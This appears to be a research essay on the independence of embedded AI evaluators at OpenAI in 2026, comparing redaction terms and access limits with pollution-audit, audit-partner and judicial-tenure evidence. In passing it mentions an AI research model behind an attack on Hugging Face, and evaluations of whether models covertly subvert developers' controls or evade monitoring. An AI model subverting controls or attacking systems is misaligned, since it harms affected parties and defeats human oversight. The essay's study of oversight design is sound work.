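The complaint about effective altruism is harder to test because it concerns what people believe and whom they know, which can't be settled by checking dates. It also seems to imply the opposite bias. Someone who suspects the movement of exaggerating the dangers of AI would expect its members to raise too many alarms, while someone worried about ties to OpenAI would expect too few. METR could best answer both suspicions by showing its evidence, but OpenAI controlled how much of it the public could see. Confidential evidence gives readers more reason to judge a report by who wrote it, and critics more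 reason to attack its authors.

This criticism may also affect who gets to evaluate models. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies, and that there is a race to decide who will do the job. A whole organisation can therefore lose work because critics attack one person's connections.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

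Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact. Forlini (2026) describes the competing accounts of the dismissals in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

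OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its policies, but did not disclose details or link the dismissals to METR or the incident. In a public statement on 9 October, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, it said the decision followed "a thorough investigation".

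In a joint letter published the day before, the researchers denied any foul play in their communication with METR and denied leaking concerns to a news site about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at the company, and that OpenAI might use them to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

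Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

There is not enough public evidence to determine who is right. If Korbak's account is accurate, his dismissal was directly connected to an outside investigation. The reason Wang was given has no obvious connection to one, although she too warned colleagues that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding details of a personnel case, but secrecy would equally hide a bad decision. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence and report a conclusion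 without publishing anyone's messages.

Whatever the reviewer found, the dismissals may lead some OpenAI staff to decide that it is safer to say less to the next evaluator. Staff know that a guard escorted Korbak, METR's main contact, out of the building and that he blames his dismissal on his dealings with METR. Anonymity could not have protected him from his employer, because OpenAI had to know who its technical contact was. In the Forum's open letter, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against embedded evaluators, but made no such request for employees who speak to them.

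### Who controls what evaluators publish

Evaluators were negotiating privately with OpenAI and Anthropic while OpenAI and the three researchers argued in public. On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Under one proposal, company employees would have watched embedded teams at work. Another would have barred evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

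Both measures would protect secrets but could make evaluators less independent. Staff may speak less freely with a colleague watching, and an evaluator who can work with only one developer at a time has more to lose if that developer is unhappy.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that firms still getting to know its models need its approval for their reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking a veto over entire reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators can disclose large cuts.

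The two sources would not give their names because the talks were private. Anonymity let the public learn about a dispute the companies had not announced, but readers could not tell whether either source was negotiating for an evaluator and wanted better terms.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo would send six people for four months to investigate whether models might covertly subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR also reached a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again. Transluce would spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems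 such as deception, and Goodfire would help the company monitor and debug training.

### Choosing and paying the evaluators

OpenAI chose all four groups. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it also reviews and approves the Transluce staff who will work on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models. But OpenAI has a much stronger reason to exclude somebody with ties to a competitor than somebody who hopes to work at OpenAI. Transluce or an outside body needs to check for staff who hope to work there.

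This clause also rules out hiding an embedded evaluator's identity from the developer, because OpenAI must approve evaluators by name before they come to its offices. Escrowed identity could still work for people who test a model remotely.

Transluce and its staff accept no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR's arrangement in August was similar. Free computing is a weaker inducement than cash because an evaluator cannot spend it on salaries, but a developer can still influence the work by deciding how much to provide. METR asked OpenAI to let its investigators use GPT-5.6 Sol faster, and OpenAI raised the limit tenfold between the first visit and the third. METR called this very helpful, but a less cooperative company could have refused.

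Anthropic, by contrast, was paying its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, according to an earlier report by the technology site that published Stan's article. The site also reported that Anthropic had acknowledged in its announcement that the arrangement should not work this way.

Goodfire's position is also awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. He reads the refusal as evidence of Goodfire's motives, but thinks the new arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. The work could make models safer without giving the public much of a check on OpenAI. The open letter's signatories would bar evaluators that a developer owns or that do other significant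 business with it. Their wording doesn't cover a possible future sale, although that could matter more to an evaluator than any fee.

### Redactions, interviews and the right to disclose them

The terms on redaction changed over the year, as the table shows.

| Terms | What the company could keep out of the report | What evaluators could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR, June | Conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information | That OpenAI had to approve the post and had this legal right |
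| METR, August | Any non-public information | The broad terms, and whether important information was missing |
| Apollo, November | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable | How the cuts affected its conclusions |
| Transluce, November | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
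| AI Evaluator Forum's letter, September | Information affecting intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, for a limited time | Methods, findings, access and the broader terms |

In June, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the evaluation only for confidential material, and OpenAI appears to have kept to it. But METR warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Similarly, the companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

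Apollo's November terms are a clear improvement on an informal understanding because they let OpenAI ask Apollo to withhold evidence for being confidential, but not for looking bad. In practice the two reasons can be hard to separate. Someone still has to decide which one applies to a particular detail, and the parties may disagree. One person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that what a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

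A bigger problem is that the agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, at least one of which its staff will study. The Hugging Face attack came mostly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If METR had been bound by the same clause, it could have published little of its August report. OpenAI would still have received the findings, and so would the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which is due to get an unredacted copy of Transluce's work. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redaction to that committee, so it can appeal beyond the staff whose work it is checking, though only to a body within OpenAI's own foundation.

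The terms for staff interviews are the most delicate. Apollo cannot publish information from these interviews unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is sensible because an employee can be mistaken, and a formal attestation makes the company answerable if the information is false.

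But asking for an attestation can expose the employee. If only four people knew about a failed safety test and Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm it, OpenAI can narrow the source to those four. After the October dismissals, an employee might reasonably prefer to keep quiet. Apollo could reduce the danger by asking OpenAI to confirm the same long list of facts in every assessment, including many that no employee had mentioned. As with the garbled surveys of Bangladeshi workers, a question on the list would then be weak evidence that anyone had talked. This would work for predictable questions, but not for one that only an insider's information could have prompted.

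In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls the right to explain these limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. The right makes censorship less attractive, because readers who know that OpenAI removed important evidence can trust the remaining conclusions less. It works only if evaluators use it. They have to judge whether a cut was important enough to mention, and METR's footnote shows that concern for a relationship can influence such judgements.

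A standard form would leave less to the evaluator's discretion. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its conditions in its final report, and has promised to list the extra access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If other evaluators do the same, readers can compare terms between reports and see when one group accepted restrictions that another refused.

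### Pressure on people and pressure on organisations

By December, evaluators were complaining mainly about access. Transluce had said from the start that its pilot did not give it access comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether its safeguards would detect them doing so.

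OpenAI presents these agreements as a first phase. It says each evaluator gets what its assessment needs, which can include unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and discussions with staff. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme because it is voluntary, but should also recognise that it falls short of what Altman pledged. The fears in the dismissed researchers' letter proved at most half right. OpenAI kept working with METR, and although the access it offered was narrower than promised, nothing public connects that to the dismissals.

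Most of the pressure described here works through organisations. OpenAI decided which period METR could investigate, how long its staff could stay, which models they could run and how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote. It can now refuse Transluce's requests for further access. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce's six weeks run from early December to about mid-January, so it may be writing up one assessment while negotiating the next. Leaving the report unsigned would not change the incentive this creates.

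Some pressure does reach individuals. METR's staff faced criticism for their beliefs and relationships, and three OpenAI employees lost their jobs for disputed reasons. Keeping the METR investigators' names from the public might have spared them some of the criticism, but it would also have hidden the connection to OpenAI's foundation. OpenAI would still have known who they were, so public anonymity for embedded evaluators, like a confidential contract, keeps information from the public but not from the company.

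Evaluators have reason to accept imperfect terms, because access is voluntary and a developer can send away those it finds too demanding. METR argued in June that it was useful to try out third-party evaluations without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. The August investigation partly supports this, since a planned two-day visit led to a much fuller account than OpenAI's first offer would have allowed. But the public may mistake a voluntary exercise for oversight, so disclosing the terms is very important. Several legislatures have been considering laws that guarantee access, which would weaken developers' hold over evaluators.

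There is less evidence on whether companies act on evaluators' findings. OpenAI supplied more data when METR pointed out gaps, and METR says the company's own report on the incident drew partly on the outside investigation. OpenAI also has preliminary plans for METR to test its monitoring again. These are signs of cooperation, but they don't establish that OpenAI fixed what went wrong in July, which METR could not check because the planned fixes were outside its scope.

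In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. Neither Transluce's published terms nor the open letter's five conditions require a developer to respond to a finding. A simple addition would be to have the developer publish a reply to each serious finding within a set time, stating what it will change or why it will change nothing. Evaluators could then check on their next visit whether it had made the promised changes.

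## Auditors who are chosen and paid by the firms they audit

OpenAI picked its own embedded evaluators, and companies in most other industries pick their own auditors too. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that they knew of no auditing market in which the audited company did not hire the auditor directly. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to run an experiment that changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors of industrial pollution. Regulators of financial audits in Britain and the United States have tried a smaller change, publishing the name of the person in charge of an audit while still letting the client choose and pay the auditor.

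### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. A heavily polluting plant had to hire and pay a certified audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

The safeguards were strict on paper. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. The plant and the regulator both knew which firm had written each report, so anonymity was not the problem.

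Even so, auditors, plants and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying about 24,000 on average, and some people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

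Independent teams repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' reports. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The repeat measurements showed 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% between 75% and 100% of it. An auditor who makes up a figure just under the limit saves the cost of measuring and gives the regulator little reason to look more closely.

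### What the experiment changed

The study covered all 473 plants that seemed to qualify for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly put 233 of them into a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
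- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost and leave a small profit. This is pooled funding, in which no plant pays its own auditor.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this type themselves, re-measured a random 20% of readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit. The typical visit came ten days after the auditor's.
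- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants in the old system. They found 56% of readings within the limit, while auditors had reported about 85%, a gap of 29 percentage points. In the new system the gap was about 5 points, so false reports of compliance had fallen by roughly 80%. Adjusting for plants that filed no report lowers the estimated drop from 23 points to 19.

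A passing reading therefore became much more reliable. If auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, about 34% of the readings they passed in the old system were false, compared with about 8% in the new one. Auditors evidently still made up some readings, since 39% of their particle readings in the new system fell in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

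About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than plants in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution fell clearly, but air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator had rarely acted severely against plants slightly over the limit, so they had little to fear from an honest report. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than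 10% of cases.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, though they call these figures far from definitive.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test the changes separately, and some would probably have done little alone. An assigned auditor who was paid too little would still have skipped the measurements. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checked could have pocketed the extra money or taken a bribe. And if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought auditors business despite occasional checks.

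The data do rule out some explanations. Nine audit firms worked in both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms. A firm had the same name, certificate and past record at both kinds of plant, yet it reported differently depending on who had hired it and who might check. (When the researchers allow for the pollution actually present, using the smaller set of repeat measurements, the comparison within firms points the same way but is not statistically significant.)

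Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped. Reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed then could have caused the rise. The bonuses also cannot explain all of the increase in reported pollution, because auditors in the new system had been reporting more since the first season, when accuracy did not yet affect their pay.

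Weaker evidence suggests that re-measurement made a difference by itself. When the colleges began visiting plants in the old system, audit firms that had recently had a client re-measured became more accurate at other plants in that system, which still chose and paid their auditors. The firms had apparently realised that somebody might check any of their work.

Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have changed much. They estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not doing it, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Auditors could afford to do honest work at the higher fee, but many would still have earned more by not doing it.

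### Naming the partner in charge of a financial audit

Accounting firms audit the companies that hire them, and an engagement partner leads each audit and takes responsibility for it. In Britain, these partners must sign the audit report in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Shareholder involvement*, an earlier policy proposal from the British accountancy institute ICAEW, recommended publishing partners' names in response to shareholders' concerns.

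Accounts are harder to re-measure than chimney smoke, so researchers look for indirect signs of audit quality. One is abnormal accruals. Accruals are income and costs that a company records before cash changes hands, and unusually large ones can mean that managers are manipulating profits.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies in the first year of the signature rule with the year before, and with matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. British companies' abnormal accruals fell, and they became less likely to meet an earnings threshold. Meeting one can be a sign that managers have raised reported profits slightly. Auditors expressed reservations in more of their reports and charged significantly higher fees.

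The higher fees fit the idea that partners did more work. In *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*, Posner reproduces a passage from the paper suggesting that accountable partners may collect more evidence, look for better evidence and report more conservatively. But partners might have charged more only because signing exposed them to more personal risk. Posner also quotes a trade article's caution that the study does not establish cause and effect.

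The American rule is milder. In 2009, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, considered requiring partners to sign audit reports. Accounting firms replied that partners already had every reason to be careful and that signing would expose them to more lawsuits. The PCAOB chose a separate form instead. Since 31 January 2017, firms have had to use it to name the partner on the PCAOB's website within 35 days after the audit report first appears in a filing with the financial regulator.

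*What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) first simply compares American companies before and after the rule. Abnormal accruals fell, as did a score that predicts misstated accounts, and fees rose. Taken alone, these results would suggest that naming partners worked, although auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls seemed to get slightly worse.

But audits might have changed that year even without the rule, so Cunningham and colleagues compared the same companies with two groups that the rule should not have affected. One group was large companies that had already named their audit partner at shareholder meetings and put the recordings or transcripts online. The other was companies whose auditors had signed their reports in the seven months before the rule began.

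Most of the apparent improvement disappeared. Eight of nine quality measures showed no significant effect. The exception was how promptly companies recorded bad news in their earnings. Fees rose by about 4% compared with the companies that had already named their partners, but not compared with the other group or a third group of British companies.

A statistically insignificant result does not rule out a real effect, so the size of the uncertainty matters. For abnormal accruals, the comparison with companies that had already named their partners gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.019 to 0.014. Carcello and Li's comparable estimate for Britain was −0.041, so any average effect in the United States was probably much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence of lower accruals at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits, but the pattern was not consistent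 across other measures of quality.

### Why the results differ

The two papers share an author, Chan Li, and both compare one year before a rule with one year after it. Differences between the rules and the countries therefore seem more likely to explain the results than a difference in the researchers' general approach.

British partners sign the audit report, while American partners' names go on a form that few people read. Signing might make partners feel more responsible, as some American investor groups argued when they asked for a signature. But Blay and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found no substantial change in audit quality after Dutch partners had to start signing. The signature is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

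It probably matters more who could already punish a bad audit. Before 2017, American partners faced private lawsuits and PCAOB inspections, and their firms knew who had led each audit. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, studied a period when the public did not know partners' names. They found that when a company had to correct its published accounts, the partner responsible often stopped working for that client and for others. The other clients may not have known about the mistake, so the accounting firm probably moved the partner. The new form gave the public information that the partner's employer already had and was acting on. Britain did not allow class action lawsuits, so partners there may have felt less pressure to begin with.

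Timing could also have exaggerated the British result. The signature rule arrived just after the 2008 financial crisis, when auditors had many other reasons to be cautious. Comparing Britain with other countries removes this effect only if the crisis changed audits by about the same amount everywhere.

Investors don't seem to have made much use of the American audit partners' names at first. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) mentions early research that found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared. A partner's record might become more useful as it grows, because investors can learn little from a single audit about how careful the partner is.

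### What names are good for

Publishing names helps outsiders find conflicts of interest. Australia has required audit partners to be named since the 1970s. Monroe, Hossain and others, whose Australian research is reported in CPA Practice Advisor, argue that investors can use the names of audit partners and of the client's audit committee members to spot networks that may weaken an audit. Such ties might, for example, make an auditor less willing to warn that a company could go out of business. Similarly, a reporter used the names on METR's signed report to spot a family tie to the OpenAI foundation's board.

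Withholding names can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. The accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and it did not name the partners involved. According to *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* (2023), investors could not tell which partners had left because of the scandal and which had finished their normal term with a client. The scandal also shows that auditors can learn which audits will be inspected, and re-measurement deters careless work only if they don't know this in advance.

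Naming audit partners publicly might even lead to worse staffing. *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, by Deng, Kim and Ye, presents a theoretical model in which an accounting firm may deliberately assign partners to the wrong clients. The firm does this to hold back its partners' careers, because published names help other employers recognise talent. A small evaluation group that keeps losing its best-known staff to AI companies could face the same temptation.

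Overall, there is much better evidence for changing who selects, pays and checks auditors than for publishing their names. But the comparison is not quite fair to naming, because the Gujarat researchers could measure the truth directly, while those studying financial audits had to rely on rough signs of quality. The researchers also didn't test naming where the client has no say in who audits it. The British and American rules made partners better known but left companies free to hire a more lenient accounting firm.

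The new system in Gujarat depended on somebody knowing who the auditors were, because the researchers could not have scored a firm's accuracy, or paid it accordingly, without knowing which readings it had taken. But only whoever ran the system needed that information, so the public could have been given code numbers instead of the firms' names.

### Re-measuring an AI evaluation

The engineering colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same technology. Some parts of an AI evaluation are almost as easy to repeat. If the developer keeps an exact copy of the model, a second team can run the same hacking tasks under the same conditions and compare the success rates, allowing for some random variation. OpenAI said that even its own researchers could no longer use the model behind most of the agents in METR's August investigation, so nobody could have repeated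 the tests on those agents. Re-measurement would therefore require developers to keep every evaluated model usable.

An open-ended search for weaknesses is much harder to check. If one red-teamer finds a serious flaw in three weeks and another does not, the second may have been careless or unlucky. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman, in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. A supervising body could similarly have flaws planted in some copies of a model and record which evaluators found them. This should work well against carelessness but less well against capture, since the developer would probably have to help plant the flaws and could tell a friendly evaluator which ones to report.

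Random repeat checks are also more likely to miss an evaluator who does few evaluations. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each audit had a 20% chance of a repeat visit, a team with 15 plants would have only a 3.5% chance of avoiding all checks (0.8¹⁵). An evaluator who finishes two AI evaluations a year would have a 64% chance (0.8²). Lowering that to 3.5% would require repeating about 81% of all evaluations, which would be very expensive. Repeating a random fifth of the tests within every evaluation would be cheaper, and every evaluator would be checked.

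### Assigning and paying AI evaluators

Random assignment works best when many auditors can do the same job. In Gujarat, 18 firms worked in the new system in the first year and 27 in the second, and more wanted to take part than the researchers needed. OpenAI's four evaluation groups have different specialties, so it would make little sense to choose randomly between Apollo and Goodfire, for example. With so few candidates, a developer could also court all of them in advance with offers of jobs and future work.

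An outside body could still choose the auditor, even from only two or three suitable groups. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works. Embedded evaluators need that time. METR's investigators were still correcting basic misunderstandings on their third visit to OpenAI. A fixed term of several years would give evaluators time to learn and stop the developer from replacing them after an unwelcome report, although a team that stays that long may grow too friendly with the developer's staff.

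Paying evaluators for accuracy needs more care. A bonus for matching a repeat measurement doesn't favour passing a model over raising an alarm, so it need not conflict with the purpose of the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against paying for particular findings. But in a small field, whoever repeats the measurement is likely to be a colleague or competitor of the first team. If evaluators earn more by agreeing with a well-known group, they may copy its judgement or quietly coordinate with it. Duflo and colleagues worry that even in Gujarat, auditors and the people checking them might start to collude after more than two years. It would help if the second team worked without seeing the first team's results.

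A common fund could replace developers' payments to AI evaluators, but METR takes no money from frontier developers and still depends on them for access to models and free computing. A developer that can refuse an assigned evaluator keeps much of the power it had when it chose its own. Under the Gujarat scheme, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, roughly 30% of the plants in the study filed no report in a given year, and under the old system the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to file.

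## Judges: tenure, elections and hidden identities

The Gujarat experiment took the choice of auditor away from the polluting plant. Courts have long worked this way, since the parties to a lawsuit normally neither choose nor pay their judge. Governments are an exception because they help decide who becomes and remains a judge, and they also appear in court as parties. The overlap is especially large on international courts, where the states that elect the judges often bring or defend the cases.

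In 2016 the United States vetoed a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which ruled on appeals in trade disputes. Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack open *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017) with this veto, as de Búrca recounts in *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack*. In their view, the US made Chang less independent by holding him accountable.

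### Two out of three

Dunoff and Pollack argue that an international court can have high levels of at most two of the following:

- Independence: judges decide on the facts and the law, free of outside influences such as the wishes of powerful states.
- Accountability: governments can discipline individual judges, mainly by refusing to reappoint them.
- Transparency: outsiders can tell how each judge voted, for example from signed dissents.

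If a judge wants a second term and the government that controls her nomination can see her votes, she has a reason to vote as it wishes. Keeping her votes secret would remove that reason but make the court less transparent. Ruling out a second term would also remove it, but the government would lose its means of disciplining her.

Dunoff and Pollack interviewed 19 current and former judges at four courts. They argue that the combination of renewable terms and visible votes creates a standing threat, but they don't claim that judges in this position have given in to governments. They also accept that their argument doesn't apply to a judge who doesn't care about reappointment.

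| Court | Term | Can judges serve again? | Can outsiders see individual votes? | What the design puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice of the European Union | Six years | Yes | No | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights | Nine years | No | Yes | Accountability |
| International Court of Justice | Nine years | Yes | Yes | Independence |

In the negotiations before the first statute of what is now the EU's court, in 1951, the Belgian delegate, Fernand Muûls, warned that six-year renewable terms would leave judges at the mercy of ministers. He asked for nine-year terms but did not get them. The Dutch delegation raised the possibility of published dissents, which was also rejected. As a kind of compensation, the French proposed the office of Advocate General, who gives a public, non-binding opinion before the judges rule. The judges issue a single judgment and do not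 reveal who disagreed or how many did.

Secret votes shield the judges of the EU Court of Justice, but its Advocates General, who also serve renewable six-year terms, publish opinions under their own names. A government therefore knows whom to blame for an opinion, though it has less to gain from pressing someone who cannot bind the court. An AI evaluation team could copy this arrangement by publishing its joint finding alongside a separate opinion from one named outsider. Readers could then compare the reasoning without learning what each team member thought.

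The member states of the European Court of Human Rights gave up renewable terms, so no government can use reappointment to reward or punish a judge for her published votes. Dunoff and Pollack prefer this combination of non-renewable terms and published votes, but judges can still come under pressure. Keller and Meier, in *Independence and Impartiality in the Judicial Trilemma*, point out that a judge's own country can prosecute her during visits home for alleged offences unrelated to her work, and could use such a case to intimidate her. Some former judges have also been pressured over their work on the court.

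Keller and Meier would therefore strengthen judges' immunity. They reason that a judge who is too frightened to find a human rights violation usually does more harm than one who escapes prosecution for a lesser offence. Keller was a judge of the court at the time and stood to benefit from stronger immunity, but the danger they describe is still real.

Judges of the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, vote by name and can seek re-election to another nine-year term. National groups formally nominate the candidates, but candidates are extremely unlikely to win without their own government's active support.

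### Accountable to whom?

Much of the criticism concerns what Dunoff and Pollack mean by accountability. Hillman (2017), who served on the Appellate Body, questions their use of reappointment to define it in *Independence at the Top of the Triangle*. De Búrca would not include accountability to governments among a court's main aims, apart from removing judges for reasons such as gross incompetence. She would look first for competent judges, fair procedures, thorough reasoning and timely decisions. According to de Búrca's summary of her reply, Isabelle Van Damme would let governments consider how competently a member had done the job, but not whether they liked the rulings.

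These objections apply to AI evaluation too. A developer that drops an evaluator after she raises an alarm holds her accountable in Dunoff and Pollack's sense, but it also puts pressure on someone who is supposed to check it. If a separate body reviewed the quality of her work, she could lose her job for careless work but not for an unwelcome finding. This would reduce the conflict between accountability and independence but not remove it, because a reviewer who dislikes a finding can usually find something careless in the work behind it.

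Hillman also asks whether transparency requires naming the judges behind each opinion. A court could publish anonymous dissents, which would tell readers why the judges disagreed. The WTO's rules kept the individual opinions of Appellate Body members anonymous, but governments could see which members had heard a case, and Chang still lost his post. Van Damme reads the veto as a signal to the whole body about how the US wanted it to rule. The US later blocked all new appointments, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear an appeal. Hiding votes gives judges little protection from a government that is willing to punish them without knowing how they voted.

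### Judges who need votes to stay

American states offer better evidence on renewable terms, because judges there decide thousands of similar cases. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Sentences grew longer as a judge's next retention vote approached, even though judges there face only a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent. Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of extra prison time to this pattern, or about 30 to 45 days per case averaged over the whole sample.

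Their explanation depends on which mistakes voters hear about. Most voters know almost nothing about a judge's record, so one publicised case can decide an election. A Chicago judge lost an election in 1986 after acquitting a man accused of attacking a police officer. When a released prisoner commits another crime, newspapers report it, and police unions and victims' groups have reason to publicise it. Overly long sentences attract less notice, since nearly every convict complains of harsh treatment. Judges who want to keep their seats therefore become harsher, whatever their own views. They may win nearly every election, but that could be because they already give voters what they want.

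By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator who depends on a developer will probably lean towards passing models, because the developer notices at once when a false alarm delays a release. An evaluator who answered to the public might lean towards failing them, especially after a widely reported accident.

Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, also analyze Pennsylvania data but dispute that all judges move in the same direction. They argue that as an election approaches, judges who seem strict tend to give lighter sentences and those who seem lenient tend to give heavier ones. If so, the total extra prison time understates how much elections change sentences, because some of the changes cancel out.

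In Washington State, trial judges face election every four years, and other lawyers can run against them. Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013), in *Crime, punishment, and politics*, found that sentences for serious crimes were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning. Judges also exceeded the range in the state's sentencing guidelines 50% more often at the end of the cycle, which accounts for much of the difference. The data cover 276,119 felony cases before 265 judges between July 1995 and December 2006. The 10% figure comes from the 18,447 cases of murder, rape, robbery and assault, in which the average sentence was 67 months, so the increase was roughly half a year.

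Berdejó and Yuchtman also tested other explanations for the cycle. Sentences for less serious crimes did not follow it, and neither did sentences in neighbouring Oregon, where judges face election on a different schedule. In Washington, sentence lengths changed abruptly at the end of the judges' own election cycle but not at the end of other officials' cycles.

Judges in their final term before retirement showed no cycle in their sentencing. The public could still find out their names and sentences, but they no longer needed anyone's vote. This suggests that the cycle comes from needing to keep the job, and that being known is not enough to produce it. Retiring judges are older and more experienced, but that would not obviously explain why their sentences stayed level while their colleagues' rose.

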